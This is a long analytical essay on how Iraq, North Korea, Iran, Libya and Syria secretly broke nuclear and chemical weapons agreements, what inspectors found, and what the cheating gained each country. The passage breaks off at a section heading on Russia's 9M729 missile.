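Iraq already had 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and the IAEA was safeguarding. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered his scientists to make a bomb from this uranium within six months. The IAEA estimated that Iraq could have extracted about 25 kilograms, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks.

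The scientists planned to dissolve the fuel, separate the uranium, enrich some of it further in a small set of centrifuges and turn it into metal. They expected to process one fuel element a day, so the 175 elements would have taken almost the whole six months. By mid-January 1991 the extraction plant was ready and workers had cut the ends off one element. The American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January and destroyed most of Tuwaitha, including the plant, before Iraq had extracted any uranium.

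The centrifuge work was further behind. Iraq had about 50 carbon-fibre rotors, but only about 20 were good enough. It had bought a machine to make more, but Jordan held it up because of the international embargo.

### How close was the bomb?

Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb vary largely because they refer to different goals. Iraq was much closer to a crude device made from reactor fuel than to a supply of weapons from its own plants. The table compares Albright's figures with those in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* and the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

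| Who made the estimate | Source of uranium | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi leadership, order of August 1990 | Reactor fuel | One bomb by the end of February 1991 |
| US intelligence at the time, quoted by the Middle East Policy Council | Reactor fuel | A device in six months to a year, too big for a missile |
| Several UN-mandated inspectors, cited by Albright | Reactor fuel | A device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year |
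| Albright | Al Tarmiya | The first 15 kilograms in 1992 at the earliest, or 1993 or later if Iraq had to use natural uranium |
| Washington Institute | Iraq's own enrichment | Probably a small arsenal by the mid-1990s, if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait |

The inspectors assumed in their estimate that Iraq would have solved its remaining problems, which included the explosive lenses that compress the uranium and the device that starts the chain reaction. Albright calls the estimate highly uncertain. He also thinks Iraq's inefficient metalworking would probably have used up the material for a second bomb. The bomb design was about 120 centimetres across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres. Iraq did not expect to finish a larger missile until 1993.

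Braut-Hegghammer's judgment that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability is therefore fair, though it might have taken Iraq years to get from a first device to reliable weapons.

### Inspectors who could go anywhere

In April 1991, as part of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the rest. Inspectors could visit any site, take samples, copy documents and question officials. The Council, which expected the job to take months, kept its trade embargo in place until the inspectors were satisfied.

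Iraq decided that spring to hide its entire nuclear and biological programmes. Its first nuclear declaration listed only material that the IAEA already knew about. Workers stripped the EMIS machines from their buildings, buried them, dug them up and moved them between sites by truck. In June inspectors found the equipment but could not get into the military camps that held it. At one camp, guards stopped the inspectors at the front gate while a convoy left by a back entrance. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 digest of the agency's reports, describes the incident. On 7 July Iraq admitted to much of its enrichment work.

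The IAEA says that one of the inspectors' first aims in Iraq was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme, and that before the war the press had speculated about secret work but nobody had given the agency hard information. The major discovery of the inspections was instead EMIS, which turned out to be Iraq's most advanced enrichment method. In September inspectors seized documents on weapon design, and officials refused to let them leave with the papers, which led to a 96-hour standoff.

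That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed equipment, documents and weapons, which Baute calls its most damaging act of concealment. This removed some of the evidence against Iraq, but also the evidence that it had disarmed. Inspectors later dug in the desert to count the remains. When Iraq had no records or wreckage to support a claim that it had destroyed an item in 1991, they could not tell whether the claim was true.

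### Hussein Kamel defects

Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Expecting him to talk, Iraq hurriedly handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of special steel for centrifuges and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 machines. It blamed Kamel for hiding them without the government's knowledge. The IAEA reported that year that Iraq had also admitted the crash programme for the first time. Iraq revealed the true role of Rashdiya as well. Coalition aircraft had never bombed that site, and inspectors had made only a cursory visit in 1991.

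Baute maintains that the inspectors had broadly uncovered the nuclear programme well before the defection. This is true of the enrichment plants, and by early 1994 the IAEA had supervised the destruction of the main facilities and the removal of all the highly enriched uranium. But for four years the inspectors missed a plan to make a bomb from fuel they had counted, even though they had rights that inspectors in the 1980s had lacked.

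The biological programme was harder to find. UNSCOM investigators traced imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and found that Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It dropped the denial after Kamel defected a few weeks later. According to Stephen Black's chapter in the Carnegie Endowment collection, Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, and UNSCOM made it declare at least 25 biological missile warheads and more than 150 bombs. The inspections also added about 30,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, to Iraq's first declaration.

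### Why the inspections ended

By 1998 the two inspection bodies had reached different conclusions. The IAEA said it had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material. UNSCOM considered Iraq's accounts of its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons incomplete. For example, Iraq could not explain what had happened to 17 tons of growth medium or 4,000 tons of chemicals used to make chemical weapons. These gaps became part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, although they did not prove that weapons remained.

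Dillon thinks outside governments also gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. He mentions a statement that sanctions would continue as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, whatever Iraq did about its weapons. Meanwhile, the Security Council was losing interest in enforcement. According to Koch and colleagues, the United States and Britain were the only permanent members that kept insisting on full compliance. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. In December the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive.

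### What secrecy was worth

Iraq never had a usable nuclear weapon. It separated about five grams of plutonium and, as far as the IAEA could establish, made no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material of any kind. It filled bombs and warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war but did not use them. Its chemical weapons helped it against Iran, but it did not gain that advantage by secretly breaking a limit on possession.

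After the war Iraq kept its trained staff and, until 1995, its hidden papers and parts. Albright quotes 1993 CIA testimony that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians and could make enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. He estimates that only a few hundred of them were important. Even so, inspectors could not remove these people's experience as easily as they could destroy a plant.

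The Security Council had imposed the embargo because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, but kept it in force largely because it did not believe that Iraq had disarmed. Under the embargo, Iraq lost tens of billions of dollars in oil revenue, and its people suffered severe hardship. If Iraq had made a truthful declaration in the summer of 1991 and let inspectors watch the destruction of its weapons, it would have lost little of what it ended up keeping.

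### If Iraq had stayed out of Kuwait

This was a poor result for Iraq, but it doesn't show that safeguards worked. The programme failed because Iraq invaded Kuwait, for reasons that had nothing to do with the programme. Without the invasion, Iraq would have faced no embargo, bombing or unrestricted inspections. The German experts would have kept helping, and the IAEA would have kept checking declared fuel. The Washington Institute's forecast of a small arsenal by the mid-1990s is therefore plausible.

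There are reasons to doubt it, though. The EMIS machines worked badly, and Albright expected their problems to hold down production for many years. Suspicion was also growing. In March 1990 British customs officers intercepted Iraq-bound electrical parts suitable for nuclear triggers, and Baute says that many open sources of information about Iraq's intentions already existed. Foreign governments might have exposed the programme before it produced a bomb. But after almost a decade they had not identified its main enrichment method, so they might well have learned too late.

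A nuclear violation can be militarily significant while it is still very small. A handful of bombs might have made the coalition unwilling to fight for Kuwait, even though they would not have given Iraq a decisive advantage over the United States. The extra tonnage in Japan's cruisers could not have had such an effect.

### How safeguards changed

Governments reacted by widening what the IAEA looks for. In the early 1990s its board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and the agency began to use satellite images and environmental samples. Wiping a surface with a cloth can pick up uranium particles that reveal whether someone has enriched uranium nearby.

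In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then declare its nuclear material and much else, including its uranium mines, enrichment research, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. Baute argues that with these powers the IAEA would have prevented Iraq from using undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

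He is probably right about Tuwaitha. But a government could still do the work elsewhere, as Iraq did at Al Tarmiya and Rashdiya, and inspectors would need a clue about where to look. More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, but no state has to accept one, and it gives inspectors less access than they had in Iraq after 1991. Inspecting every country as closely as Iraq would also take a lot of staff time. Dillon calculated that the IAEA's plan for monitoring Iraq required about 2,000 person-days of inspection a year, while the agency's safeguards department carried out 10,500 worldwide in 1998.

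## How did North Korea end up with nuclear weapons?

North Korea is the strongest evidence that cheating on an arms control agreement can benefit the violator. It broke the same treaty as Iraq, and inspectors caught it much sooner, about two months after their first inspection in 1992. Fourteen years later it tested a bomb, and it now has about 60 warheads. But it built most of that arsenal after openly leaving the treaty.

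### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, although the treaty gives new members only eighteen months to do so. By then it had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and a nearly finished reprocessing plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990.

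Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from making it. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier plutonium isotopes it contains, so a sample shows roughly how long the fuel was in use. After the plutonium is separated, one of those isotopes slowly decays into another element, americium, which helps analysts estimate when the separation took place. Plutonium and waste from a single batch should also match each other. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples did not match each other or the history North Korea had declared for the fuel. North Korea had probably reprocessed more fuel than it admitted, but the agency could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

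The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures of the kind used to store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise them. Samples of any waste inside might have shown how much plutonium was missing. In September 1992 North Korea briefly let officials into the visible part of a building at one site, but the agency later learned that there was another level underground. North Korea refused further access, saying that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on third-party information. To explain the mismatch, it said in a paper circulated by the United Nations (1995) that solution from a basic plutonium experiment had gone into the waste tank. Sampling at the two sites could have tested this claim.

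In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, using the agency's rarely used right to visit places that a state has not declared. North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea non-compliant and reported it to the UN Security Council.

The agency successfully detected North Korea's false declaration by analysing material that the country itself had handed over, after missing secret work in the 1980s on a site in Iraq that its inspectors visited regularly. North Korea's hidden stock of plutonium was also still small. Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* reports that US intelligence believed North Korea had secretly removed fuel during a 70-day shutdown in 1989. The State Department put the plutonium from this fuel at 6 to 8 kilograms and the CIA at 8 to 9, about enough for one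 bomb. Some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts estimated as much as 24 kilograms.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that although inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, the weapons programmes behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced weapons. North Korea's programme was discovered before that point, or very nearly, but the country still acquired nuclear weapons.

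### What the 1994 freeze stopped

According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea then claimed a "unique" status, partly inside and partly outside the treaty, and restricted inspections. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors make the measurements that would have revealed the reactor's history. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme.

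The result was the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two much larger reactors, and let the IAEA monitor the 8,000 rods in storage. In return, an American-led consortium promised to build two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making bomb plutonium, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would receive fuel oil in the meantime.

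The freeze kept North Korea from producing a large amount of plutonium. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, so over eight years it might have produced more than 40 kilograms, roughly as much as North Korea's entire stock today. By one American estimate, the two unfinished reactors would have made about 275 kilograms a year, enough for more than thirty bombs. North Korea never completed them. When the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited Yongbyon in 2010, cranes were dismantling the unfinished reactor there.

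The agreement also rewarded North Korea for cheating, because it let the country keep whatever plutonium it had hidden before 1992 without accounting for it for years. Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, says that the IAEA had no right to search for undeclared sites until the consortium had built a "significant portion" of the first new reactor. Harrison, an American journalist who specialised in Korea, maintains that North Korea scrupulously observed the plutonium freeze, and an American suspicion about tunnels at Kumchang-ri in 1998 was not confirmed. But North Korea was also pursuing a second route to the bomb during the freeze.

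### The enrichment charge

In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Hecker believes North Korea began working on uranium enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but sped up only in the 1990s, through its dealings with Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme and sold its technology abroad. Harrison cites a leaked CIA assessment of June 2002 that Pakistan had supplied centrifuge prototypes and blueprints. Hecker summarises later research which found that North Korean specialists had also trained at Khan's laboratory and that companies in China had helped North Korea buy equipment.

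The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it reaffirmed an earlier agreement in which the two Koreas had renounced all enrichment plants. Even Harrison, who doubted most of the American case, concluded that North Korea had technically broken both agreements. It did so secretly and denied it, so it was cheating even if its centrifuges were years from producing anything.

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. Kelly said that Kang Sok Ju, the first deputy foreign minister, had admitted to an enrichment programme (Kerr 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*). North Korea later denied this. Its foreign minister said Kang had claimed only that the country was "entitled" to such a programme, or to something more powerful.

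In November the CIA reported clear evidence that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant. It estimated that the plant could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. That month the United States and its allies decided to suspend the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It claimed that the withdrawal took effect almost at once, because only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993.

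The official American claims then became weaker. According to Jeffrey Lewis's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007), the CIA said in 2002 that North Korea was "constructing" a plant, but its later reports to Congress said only that this was North Korea's "goal", and a similar assessment covering 2003 did not mention the programme. In 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the top American intelligence official on North Korea, told a Senate committee that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had been buying equipment for a production-scale programme. They had only "mid-confidence" that the programme still existed, KPBS (2007) reported. Space War's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program* reports that DeTrani then clarified that the agencies stood by their 2002 judgement about the purchases. American officials also did not know where the enrichment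 work was taking place, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

In November 2010, North Korea itself revealed an enrichment plant. Its officials showed Hecker and two colleagues a modern hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges and made low-enriched uranium for a power reactor. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was working, but he calculated that North Korea could reconfigure the machines to make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Albright and Brannan concluded in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* (2011) that the machines appeared to copy an advanced Pakistani model.

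Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a fuel-rod workshop that North Korea had agreed to disable. The North Koreans said they had started converting it in April 2009, and foreign intelligence agencies apparently did not notice the centrifuges. North Korea could hardly have installed 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months without first building and testing some elsewhere. Hecker worried most that another plant of equal or greater size was already making bomb material.

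The discovery showed that North Korea had been lying and that Harrison was wrong to doubt that it could master the technology. But it did not show that North Korea had a large plant running by mid-decade, as the CIA had feared. In 2002 the United States was right about North Korea's intentions but probably overestimated its progress.

### Did ending the framework make things worse?

After the inspectors left, North Korea reprocessed the 8,000 rods and restarted the reactor. In January 2004 it showed Hecker a sample of the new plutonium, and in February 2005 it announced that it had nuclear weapons. It tested a plutonium device on 9 October 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2007) puts the yield at less than one kiloton, or 3 to 4 per cent of the Nagasaki bomb's.

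North Korea reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium in June 2008. Subtracting American estimates of what it had hidden before 1992 leaves about 30 kilograms, and it could get nearly all of that only because the freeze had ended. Enrichment could not have supplied as much material so quickly. Even if the plant described by the CIA had opened in 2005 and made two bombs' worth of uranium a year, it would have made enough for perhaps three or four bombs by the 2006 test. By then, North Korea had enough plutonium for at least half a dozen bombs, according to American intelligence testimony quoted in One Free Korea's *Diplomacy as Terrorism*. No public evidence shows that it had made any weapon-grade uranium.

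In the 2007 newspaper story *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, Senator Jack Reed called ending the framework a "very costly decision" that had increased North Korea's arsenal fourfold. The Bush administration reasonably argued that it made little sense to keep paying North Korea to freeze one route to the bomb while it secretly prepared another, enrichment. Enrichment did eventually become the larger source of bomb material. But that was a reason to negotiate over enrichment while the rods stayed under inspection, and a poor reason to give up control of them. For the rest of that decade, ending the framework gave North Korea more bomb material than it could have prevented.

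### What North Korea gained secretly and what it gained openly

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests. Apart from the first, the yields in this table are rough outside estimates from seismic waves.

| Date of test | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | less than 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | about 2 to 5 |
| 12 February 2013 | about 6 to 16 |
| 6 January 2016 | about 7 to 10 |
| 9 September 2016 | about 10 to 25 |
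| 3 September 2017 | well over 100, perhaps 250 |

The larger yields all came after 2003, as did most of the bomb material. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, that in January 2026 North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 90. They think nearly all the warheads are simple fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) notes that SIPRI's warhead estimate has risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023. An appendix to the chapter puts the plutonium stock at about 40 kilograms and the highly enriched uranium stock at 330 to 1,860 kilograms. A uranium bomb needs roughly three times as much material as a plutonium one, but even by the low estimate, most of the bomb material is now uranium.

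| Period | Limits that applied | Main gains | How North Korea got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1992 | NPT | Perhaps 6 to 9 kg of plutonium, on American estimates | Secretly |
| 1994–2002 | NPT and Agreed Framework | Centrifuge designs, parts and training | Secretly |
| 2003–2008 | None under the NPT, by its own account, but new promises from 2005 | About 30 kg of plutonium and the first test | Openly, apart from enrichment |
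| 2009–2026 | None that it accepted | Five more tests, probably most of its uranium, and most of its warheads | Tests openly, some enrichment secretly |

The new promises came from talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2008) summarises the February 2007 agreement as committing North Korea to disable its nuclear plants and declare "all nuclear programs". North Korea kept denying that it was enriching uranium, so its secret gains continued after 2003.

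North Korea may have built a bomb before it left the NPT. In 2003 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had made one or two simple weapons and validated the designs without a nuclear explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Calls N. Korea Nuclear Capable*. North Korea's weak test in 2006 casts doubt on that assessment. Some experts thought only part of the plutonium had exploded, though others suspected the device was deliberately small.

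In its years of cheating, North Korea acquired at most a couple of unproven bombs and a head start in enrichment. The head start mattered more, because centrifuge plants are easy to hide and now supply most of the country's bomb material. North Korea built its arsenal over the two decades after 2003, when everyone knew about the work but could not see all of it.

### Why neither force nor sanctions reversed the programme

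In 1994 the United States could have destroyed the reactor and the reprocessing plant with air strikes. It held back mainly because North Korea might have retaliated against Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. According to intelligence testimony quoted by One Free Korea, North Korea almost certainly could not defeat South Korea but could inflict hundreds of thousands of casualties. Iraq had no comparable way of retaliating against Israel in 1981 or the American-led coalition in 1991.

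An attack also became less useful over time. After 2003 the plutonium was no longer in storage at a known site, and a strike could not destroy an enrichment plant that nobody had found. In 2010 Hecker called a military attack "out of the question" and further sanctions a dead end.

In 1993 the Security Council only urged North Korea to reconsider. It imposed sanctions only after the 2006 test and tightened them most in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea already had a working arsenal. North Korea traded little with anyone except China, which supplied much of its fuel. China feared that a collapse would bring refugees and perhaps American troops to the Chinese border, so it voted for sanctions but did not press them hard enough to threaten the North Korean government's survival. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions, and in June 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang.

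Sanctions did give the United States something to bargain with. In Hanoi in 2019, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. President Trump refused, partly because the offer left out enrichment sites elsewhere. Even if Trump had accepted, Kim would have kept his existing warheads.

### A deterrent, so far

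North Korea's nuclear weapons are militarily significant. They threaten cities in South Korea and Japan and the American bases there, and would make any attempt to overthrow the government far more dangerous. Unlike the Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons, they can deter an enemy, because North Korea has announced and tested them.

But the weapons have not given North Korea a decisive advantage. The United States has thousands of warheads and has promised to defend South Korea, so a North Korean nuclear attack would probably lead to the end of the North Korean state. The weapons have not gained it any territory. North Korea has launched attacks since its first nuclear test in 2006, including the shelling of a South Korean island in 2010, but it also did so long before it had a bomb. In 1968, its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president. North Korean officials told Hecker that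 the country would keep its weapons as a deterrent for as long as American policy remained hostile.

How much safer the bomb made North Korea is uncertain, since its artillery near Seoul had already deterred an American attack in 1994. Pursuing the bomb also lost it two large power reactors that other countries had promised to build, and in 2010 an official at Yongbyon complained to Hecker that the nuclear programme had never delivered electricity. The bomb may still have been worth it for a government that cares most about its own survival.

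The arsenal could become more than a deterrent as it grows. Kristensen and Korda think North Korea is developing lower-yield warheads partly to give itself more options for using nuclear weapons. Its leaders might come to believe they could use one in a limited war without provoking an all-out response. A larger arsenal would also give them less reason to expect American missile defences to stop an attack. However, there is still no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for its intercontinental missiles.

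## Do Iran, Libya, Syria and Russia's banned missile fit the same pattern?

Like North Korea, Iran got a head start in secret and then worked largely in the open, but it has not built a bomb. Libya gave up its nuclear program before it had enriched any uranium. Syria is harder to fit the pattern because its government killed people with chemical weapons after promising to give them all up. Russia secretly developed a missile that differed from its legal ones mainly in where it was launched from.

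### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Hiding the construction may have been legal, because Iran's safeguards arrangements then required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors later found that Iran had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which was a clear breach. Iran's centrifuge designs came from the Khan network, which also supplied North Korea.

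In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France disclosed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew the plant was about to be exposed. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

Iran had also worked on the weapon itself. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and continued some of the work until 2009, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills.

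Iran made its most dangerous nuclear material openly. A 2015 agreement capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran exceeded the cap in steps that it announced, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had regularly measured the stock until that month.

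On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites, according to an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). The same day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

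The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium and that inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since the strikes. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. A second war had begun on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister as saying that inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

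Up to June 2025, Iran's secret gains were limited to centrifuge technology, two unfinished plants and some weapons research, and other governments discovered both plants before they were producing. Events since then are less certain. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding, and the usual assumption is that its 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still near Isfahan. But that amount would fit on a truck, and a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapon grade, because most of the work has already been done. If Iran did this, it would be using material that it had produced openly and that inspectors had lost track of during a war.

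Iran has suffered heavily over its nuclear program and still has no nuclear weapon. Sanctions cut its oil exports for years, and it has now been bombed in two wars. Iraq is the only other country in this history to have suffered comparable harm.

### Libya

Libya, an NPT member since 1975, tried to buy a ready-made bomb programme. It bought centrifuges from the Khan network from 1997 and later ordered 10,000 of a better model. If they had worked properly, those 10,000 could have enriched enough uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. The network also supplied uranium gas for the centrifuges and drawings of a Chinese-designed warhead.

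Libya was years from being able to use any of this. It had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had never put uranium through them. It had not received the rotors for the better model, which are the hardest part to make. Libya also told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to assess the warhead drawings.

Buying from a smuggling network also exposed Libya to detection, because British and American intelligence had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts. In December Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced he was giving up the programme, and American aircraft soon flew the most sensitive equipment to the United States.

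It is unclear how much the interception influenced Gaddafi. Libya had approached Britain about a deal seven months earlier, in March 2003, because it wanted an end to the sanctions imposed over its support for terrorism. The Bush administration gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. The seized parts probably made it harder for Gaddafi to hold back some of the nuclear programme, since he could no longer be sure what Britain and the United States knew.

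Gaddafi did hold back some chemical weapons. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. After rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities found several hundred mustard-filled shells that he had never declared. He had not used them, even when he was losing the war.

Libya's nuclear programme cost perhaps a hundred million dollars or more and produced no weapon, though giving it up helped get American sanctions lifted. Of the four countries, Libya best supports the view that secret gains stay limited, but its programme failed largely because it lacked engineers. The same supplier's goods were far more useful to Iran and North Korea.

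### Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States later published evidence that it was a reactor modelled on North Korea's at Yongbyon and built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had hidden the reactor's outline behind extra walls and a false roof. Construction had gone on for about six years, and American officials believed the reactor was close to starting. Syria never got any plutonium from it. Syria cleared the ruins, denied the allegations and did not retaliate, and the Security Council took no action.

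Syria's case differed because it already had a large stock of chemical weapons when it promised to disarm. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. American intelligence put the dead at more than 1,000, according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it could legally possess the weapons, but using them broke the Geneva Protocol. President Bashar al-Assad brought Syria into the Convention that autumn to avert American air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them.

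The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for the Convention, found gaps in Syria's declaration and could never confirm that it was complete. In March 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Ltamenah, a town in the north-west, and in April they dropped it on nearby Khan Shaykhun, killing around 90 people. International investigators blamed the government for both attacks, but Syria and Russia rejected their findings. Part of the evidence was hexamine, a chemical that Syria added when it made sarin. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Abdulghany, 2026) calls it a technical signature that linked government forces to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah.

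The physical proof emerged only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened sites and archives to inspectors. In May 2026 they found 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 munitions like the rockets fired at Ghouta, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*. They also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Syria then reported another production plant, two storage sites and a further chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*). The treaty classes these bombs as unfilled munitions, so Assad had probably kept the means to make and deliver sarin rather than a large stock of filled weapons.

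The search continues. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that was probably connected with chemical weapons, and Syria's envoy to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Libya's hidden shells were also found only after a change of government, so other governments may be hiding similar stocks that nobody will find while they stay in power.

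Assad kept a much smaller stockpile than he gave up, and it did not decide the war. Rebels held Khan Shaykhun for more than two years after the attack there. Russian air power and Iranian-backed ground forces did far more to keep Assad in office. The best evidence that a chemical attack won territory comes from Douma, near Damascus, where rebels agreed to leave a day after a chlorine attack killed more than 40 people in April 2018. But the rebels were already close to defeat after a long siege. The government also did not need a hidden stockpile for that attack, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical.

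Even so, Syria makes the other cases less reassuring. Military significance is a standard for rival states, which can rearm or leave a treaty when they discover a violation. The people of Khan Shaykhun had neither option, and a few dozen bombs that would barely have mattered to a foreign army were enough to commit mass murder in an undefended town.

Assad also faced little punishment for keeping some of his chemical weapons. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in 2018 it joined Britain and France in striking three sites after the one on Douma. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this threatened his rule. His 2013 promise to disarm had spared him air strikes that might have done so, which was the main reward for disarming.

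### Russia and the 9M729

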